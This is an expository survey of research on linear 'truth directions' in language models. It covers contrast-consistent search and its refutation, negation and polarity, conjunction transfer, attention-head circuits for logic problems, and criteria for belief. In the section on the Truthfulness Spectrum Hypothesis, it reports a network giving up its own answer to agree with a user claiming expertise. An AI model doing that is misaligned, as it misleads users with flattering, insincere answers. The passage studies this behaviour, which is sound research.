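In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes like this on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer at each position in the text. One of their training sets has 1,116 sentences about the locations of cities. With so many more weights than sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the training set, even a random one, so its accuracy is informative only on sentences it wasn't trained on.

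Even that accuracy can mislead, because a probe may have memorised its labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes that read off grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot represent made-up labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on nouns, its success with nouns is weak evidence about the network. The alignment maps that worked on untrained language models had the same fault, and Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for mappings allow too many claims about representation.

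Truth probes do not seem to need extra complexity. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types, including a small neural network, and the two most accurate are linear. It is harder to work out which property a probe has found. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that test sets have to consist of settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and widely believed. They had earlier examined a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences with "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

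### Using negation to find truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this weakness into a training method. Its contrast-consistent search trains a probe using the law that a sentence and its negation have opposite truth values, without any true/false labels.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and runs the network on both texts. Subtracting the average activations for each answer stops the probe from simply detecting the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

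$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. But a probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method then averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, and the answer is "yes" if the result is above 0.5. In the second case the average is 0.85.

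Burns and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-J, T5 and UnifiedQA, on ten sets of questions. They left T0 out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels.

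Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the networks by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found similar results when the prompt started with correct answers, so the network may not have been imitating the errors. This weakens the result as evidence that the probe can recover what a network encodes as true even when its output is wrong.

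The training cannot determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", because a statement and its negation still get opposite values if true and false are swapped throughout. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate. They say conjunction could in principle settle the question. If two statements get opposite values, their conjunction must be false, so the probe's answer for the conjunction is the one that means "no". This works because swapping true and false turns AND into OR.

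### Why one law is too weak

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special claim to satisfy this training objective. Let $h$ be any function that gives each question $q$ a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The first term is then $\big(h(q) - h(q)\big)^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question $q$ with $h(q)$. For 600 training questions there are $2^{600}$ such functions, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$.

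Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem applies to any probe, even an imperfect one. Wherever the probe gives an answer we don't want, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second drops from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula checks only for probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ as well, which gives both pairs the same loss. So for any probe and any set of answers we choose, some probe gives those answers with the same corrected loss as the original.

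As with the other triviality arguments, a proof that rivals exist doesn't show that training will produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on positive and negative film reviews, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many of the 50 training runs the probe predicted the added word perfectly.

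In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They might have registered only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice. A version of T5 trained further to follow instructions was less affected, but it showed the same pattern when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times.

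Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard method for finding the main direction of variation, which ignores negation, gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search, so the logical law seems to have contributed little to the results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a likely reason, which is that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

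Adding more laws would rule out more assignments of truth values, but logic alone cannot determine which of the remaining assignments matches the actual world. For the sentences $A$, $B$ and $A \wedge B$ and their negations, the law of negation leaves three free choices, and so eight assignments. The law of conjunction reduces these to four, one for each interpretation of $A$ and $B$. No further law of propositional logic can remove any of the four, because every interpretation satisfies all such laws.

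The second law, conjunction, eliminates some rivals. Suppose that, of three people, the first and second believe $A$, and the second and third believe $B$. A majority believes each sentence, but only one person believes both, so "most people believe it" violates the law of conjunction. This property still obeys the law of negation if everyone has an opinion on every sentence. But neither law rules out the beliefs of a single consistent person, and Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many different people.

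### What happens to "not" inside the network

Most other studies train the probe on labelled sentences and then test it on a different kind. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation of why probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They describe the activations for a sentence as

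$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity direction.

To see how this works, give $t_G$ length 1 and place $t_P$ at right angles to it with length $k$. Leaving out the average, true affirmative sentences lie at $(1, k)$ and false ones at $(-1, -k)$. A probe trained on these points along $(1, k)$. True negated sentences lie at $(1, -k)$, so the probe scores them at $1 - k^2$:

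| Length $k$ of the polarity part | Score of a true affirmative sentence | Score of a true negated sentence | Result for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | always wrong |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | chance |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | always right |

Later layers of Llama-3.1-8B seem to match lower rows of this table. Poulis and colleagues measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, meaning they almost always scored the false sentence higher. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated,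 and the same kind of probe also worked on negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture polarity, a surface feature. But a probe that responded only to the word "not" would give all negated sentences the same score, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. To get almost every comparison backwards, a probe has to distinguish cities that are in the named country from cities that aren't. In the formula, $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the sentence without its "not" is true. The early layers may therefore encode the truth value of $A$ and the later ones the truth value of $\neg A$. Alternatively, the early layers may encode only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Poulis and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, but an interchange intervention could test whether changing the early value reverses the later one.

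The middle and late layers also did well on conjunctions. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts worked on sentences that joined two of them with "and". It also worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is logically a conjunction. With a list of five cities, "exactly 2" amounts to a disjunction of ten longer conjunctions, and transfer failed. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did carry some information about truth, but in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues did not test plain disjunctions such as "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain".

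Probes trained on arithmetic had a similar limit. A probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual sentences, despite the large change of topic, but one trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Asking in the prompt whether the sentence was correct also made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those from bare sentences.

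The choice of language model probably matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses Llama networks of 7 to 70 billion parameters to test the hypothesis that how well a probe transfers to negated sentences depends more on the network than on the type of probe. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small language models, a single direction captures less of the available information when the network has learned fewer of the facts.

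### One truth direction or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the form of the sentence, testing Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour as ethical or not. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the network gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

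This failure is partly due to post-training, which turns a network that predicts text into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on these insincere answers before post-training and 0.62 afterwards.

A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the insincere answers, did well on all of them, but this doesn't show that there is only one truth direction. Ying and colleagues found one general direction, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found several more, all at right angles to one another and accurate across topics, as well as directions that worked for only one topic. Several vehicles can therefore pass the same probing test. Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of indeterminacy in much smaller networks.

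Interventions might show which of these directions the network uses. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it answered factual questions, and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a plausible wrong one. On average, the topic-specific directions raised the ratio of right to wrong by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These small effects changed the network's confidence without reliably changing its answers. They suggest that the network does not rely on the direction with the best claim to mean "true" in general. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction is only a mixture of the specific ones, and that the specific ones are what causally affect the output.

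Steering of this kind is also a weaker test than an interchange intervention. If a direction encodes the truth value of $A$, reversing that value should reverse the network's answer on $\neg A$, and on $A \wedge B$ whenever $B$ is true. A change in confidence on quiz questions doesn't show whether these logical relations hold.

### Truth values the network fails to use

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares what a probe can read from a network with what the network answers. Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in both OLMo 2 and Apertus before post-training, but the networks' answers were much worse. The average answer to true statements was 0.80 standard deviations above the average answer to false ones in OLMo 2, and 0.88 below it in Apertus. If the answers follow bell curves of equal width, OLMo 2 ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time,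 and Apertus about 27%. Ignoring the "not" would produce a reversal like the one in Apertus.

After post-training, the distance for OLMo 2's answers rose to 3.10, which corresponds to about 99%. The distance for the probe was 4.54 both before and after, so the information was already present, and post-training changed how the rest of the network used it. If a state's content depends on how the rest of the network uses it, as some theories hold, the state may have come to mean "this sentence is true" only during post-training, even though the probe's distance did not change.

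### Circuits for propositional inference

Researchers studying inference look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out the steps. These are usually attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The main tool is activation patching, another name for the interchange intervention. For strong evidence, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires that patching the circuit restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

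*A Implies B* (2024) examines Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on small logic problems. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the network has to give the truth value of C. It must first write a short proof, which should start with A, the fact that makes C true. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which were given only "or" problems, were right about 70% and 83% of the time. Gemma-2-27B was given both "and" and "or" problems and was right 86% of the time.

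To find the circuit, the researchers changed the question from C to E, so that the proof should start with D. They then patched the activations of individual heads from one version into the other to see which ones changed the answer. They found four groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B. One locates the rule the question is about, one moves that information to where the answer will start, one locates the relevant fact, and one picks the first word of the proof.

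To check that these 13 heads are enough, the researchers held every other head at its activations for the other question. They measured how strongly the network still preferred the right first word, with 1 for its normal preference and −1 for a full switch to the other answer:

| Heads that run normally | Preference for the right first word |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the fact-finding heads | 0.17 |
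| All but the heads that move the rule | −0.40 |
| All but the rule-finding heads | −0.97 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

Another test swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. Patching the part of each head that marks where information is stored made the rule-finding heads attend to the wrong position, so they don't always attend to the same one. This partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who doubted that we could say which stored proposition a network used. For these problems we can say which fact it used, although the fact is in the prompt and not in the weights.

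Whether the circuit in Gemma-2-9B handles disjunction is less clear. In an "or" problem, the proof starts with a true fact that the rule mentions. A network could find it by looking for a relevant letter marked "true", without representing "or". This shortcut would fail in an "and" problem with one false fact, because the false fact is decisive. Gemma-2-27B had to solve both kinds of problem, and it has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Patching in these heads' activations from a problem with the other connective strongly affected the answer. This is good evidence that the connective guides the choice of fact, but it does not show that any state holds the truth value of $A \vee B$, because the interventions concern only the first word of the proof.

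All three language models do most of this computation after they reach the question. Three-layer transformers trained only on these problems start earlier and combine the steps, and a linear probe can read a partial answer from their second layer. Two networks can therefore solve the same problems while only one has a state that represents the conclusion at a given point. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) looks for circuits for syllogisms in the same way, and defines a circuit as a part of the network that is both necessary and sufficient for the task. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits for XOR are a reason for caution about sufficiency, since many different parts of a network may be sufficient for the same task.

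### Standards for belief

Some critics argue that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things because it helps. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

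| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The values are mostly right on questions where we would expect the network to know the answer. |
| Coherence | The values are logically consistent, cover compound sentences, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence. |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for every subject. |
| Use | The representation helps to determine the output. |

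Accuracy plays a role like that of charity in Davidson's theory. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable values instead of true ones, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about why a network succeeds. They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, as the failures with negation and contrast-consistent search illustrate.

For simple facts, the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B meet the standards of accuracy and coherence fairly well. Uniformity is more doubtful, since the direction changes with the prompt and with longer calculations. Use has the weakest support. High probe accuracy doesn't make up for this, because a state that the rest of the network doesn't use isn't a belief, just as the gender neuron with no outgoing connections didn't cause verb agreement.

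Requiring accuracy also makes it hard to recognise a network that is consistently wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein want to start with true beliefs and extend the method later. *Social Priors* (2026) begins to address this problem with versions of Qwen3-32B, each trained to accept one of four competing sets of claims. The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original network and used the same direction for every version. In all 12 cases they could test, negating the claims lowered the scores of those a version had learned to accept and raised the scores of those it rejected. The direction seems to follow what the network treats as true, and not just what is true.

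Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of identifying an AI system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. The central challenge, "thought logging", is to build a program that takes the facts about a system's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and lists all its attitudes over time. Extended versions would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude. Even in humans, we can identify attitudes only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour.

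A truth probe does much less than a thought log. It scores sentences we supply, whereas a log would have to find the sentences itself. The probe also gives a single number, which doesn't distinguish what a network believes from what it supposes or what it expects Alice to say. But truth probes have to work before a thought log can, because if a log listed both $A$ and $\neg A$ as beliefs, we would need some independent evidence that the inconsistency was in the network and not the log.

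### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Map | Limits | Interventions | Rivals excluded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search finds truth | linear probe trained on negation | any yes-or-no feature can fit perfectly | none on activations | few; it also finds added words and Alice's opinion | refuted as a general method |
| A direction stands for the truth of simple facts, negations and conjunctions | linear probe on middle or late layers | changes with the prompt; fails to transfer to counting | steering along topic-specific directions, with small effects | whether a city and country go together | the information is there; its use is only partly shown |
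| One direction stands for truth on every topic | linear probe trained on all topics | several perpendicular directions work | steering, which slightly lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones | features specific to one topic | no good evidence that the network uses it |
| Answers use the truth values of negated statements | probe compared with answers | two networks before post-training | none on activations | missing information as the cause of wrong answers | weak in OLMo 2 and reversed in Apertus until post-training |
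| Thirteen heads select the relevant fact in Gemma-2-9B | one group of heads for each step | "or" problems; first word of the proof | patching, for necessity and sufficiency | a fixed position for the rule | well supported for these problems |
| Gemma-2-27B uses "and" and "or" in inference | heads that attend to the connective | the same kind of problem | patching with the connective changed | a shortcut that ignores the connective | likely |
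| The states of a language model obey propositional logic in general | no single map so far | plain disjunctions and long compounds largely untested | none that reverse one truth value and check the compounds | almost none | not established |
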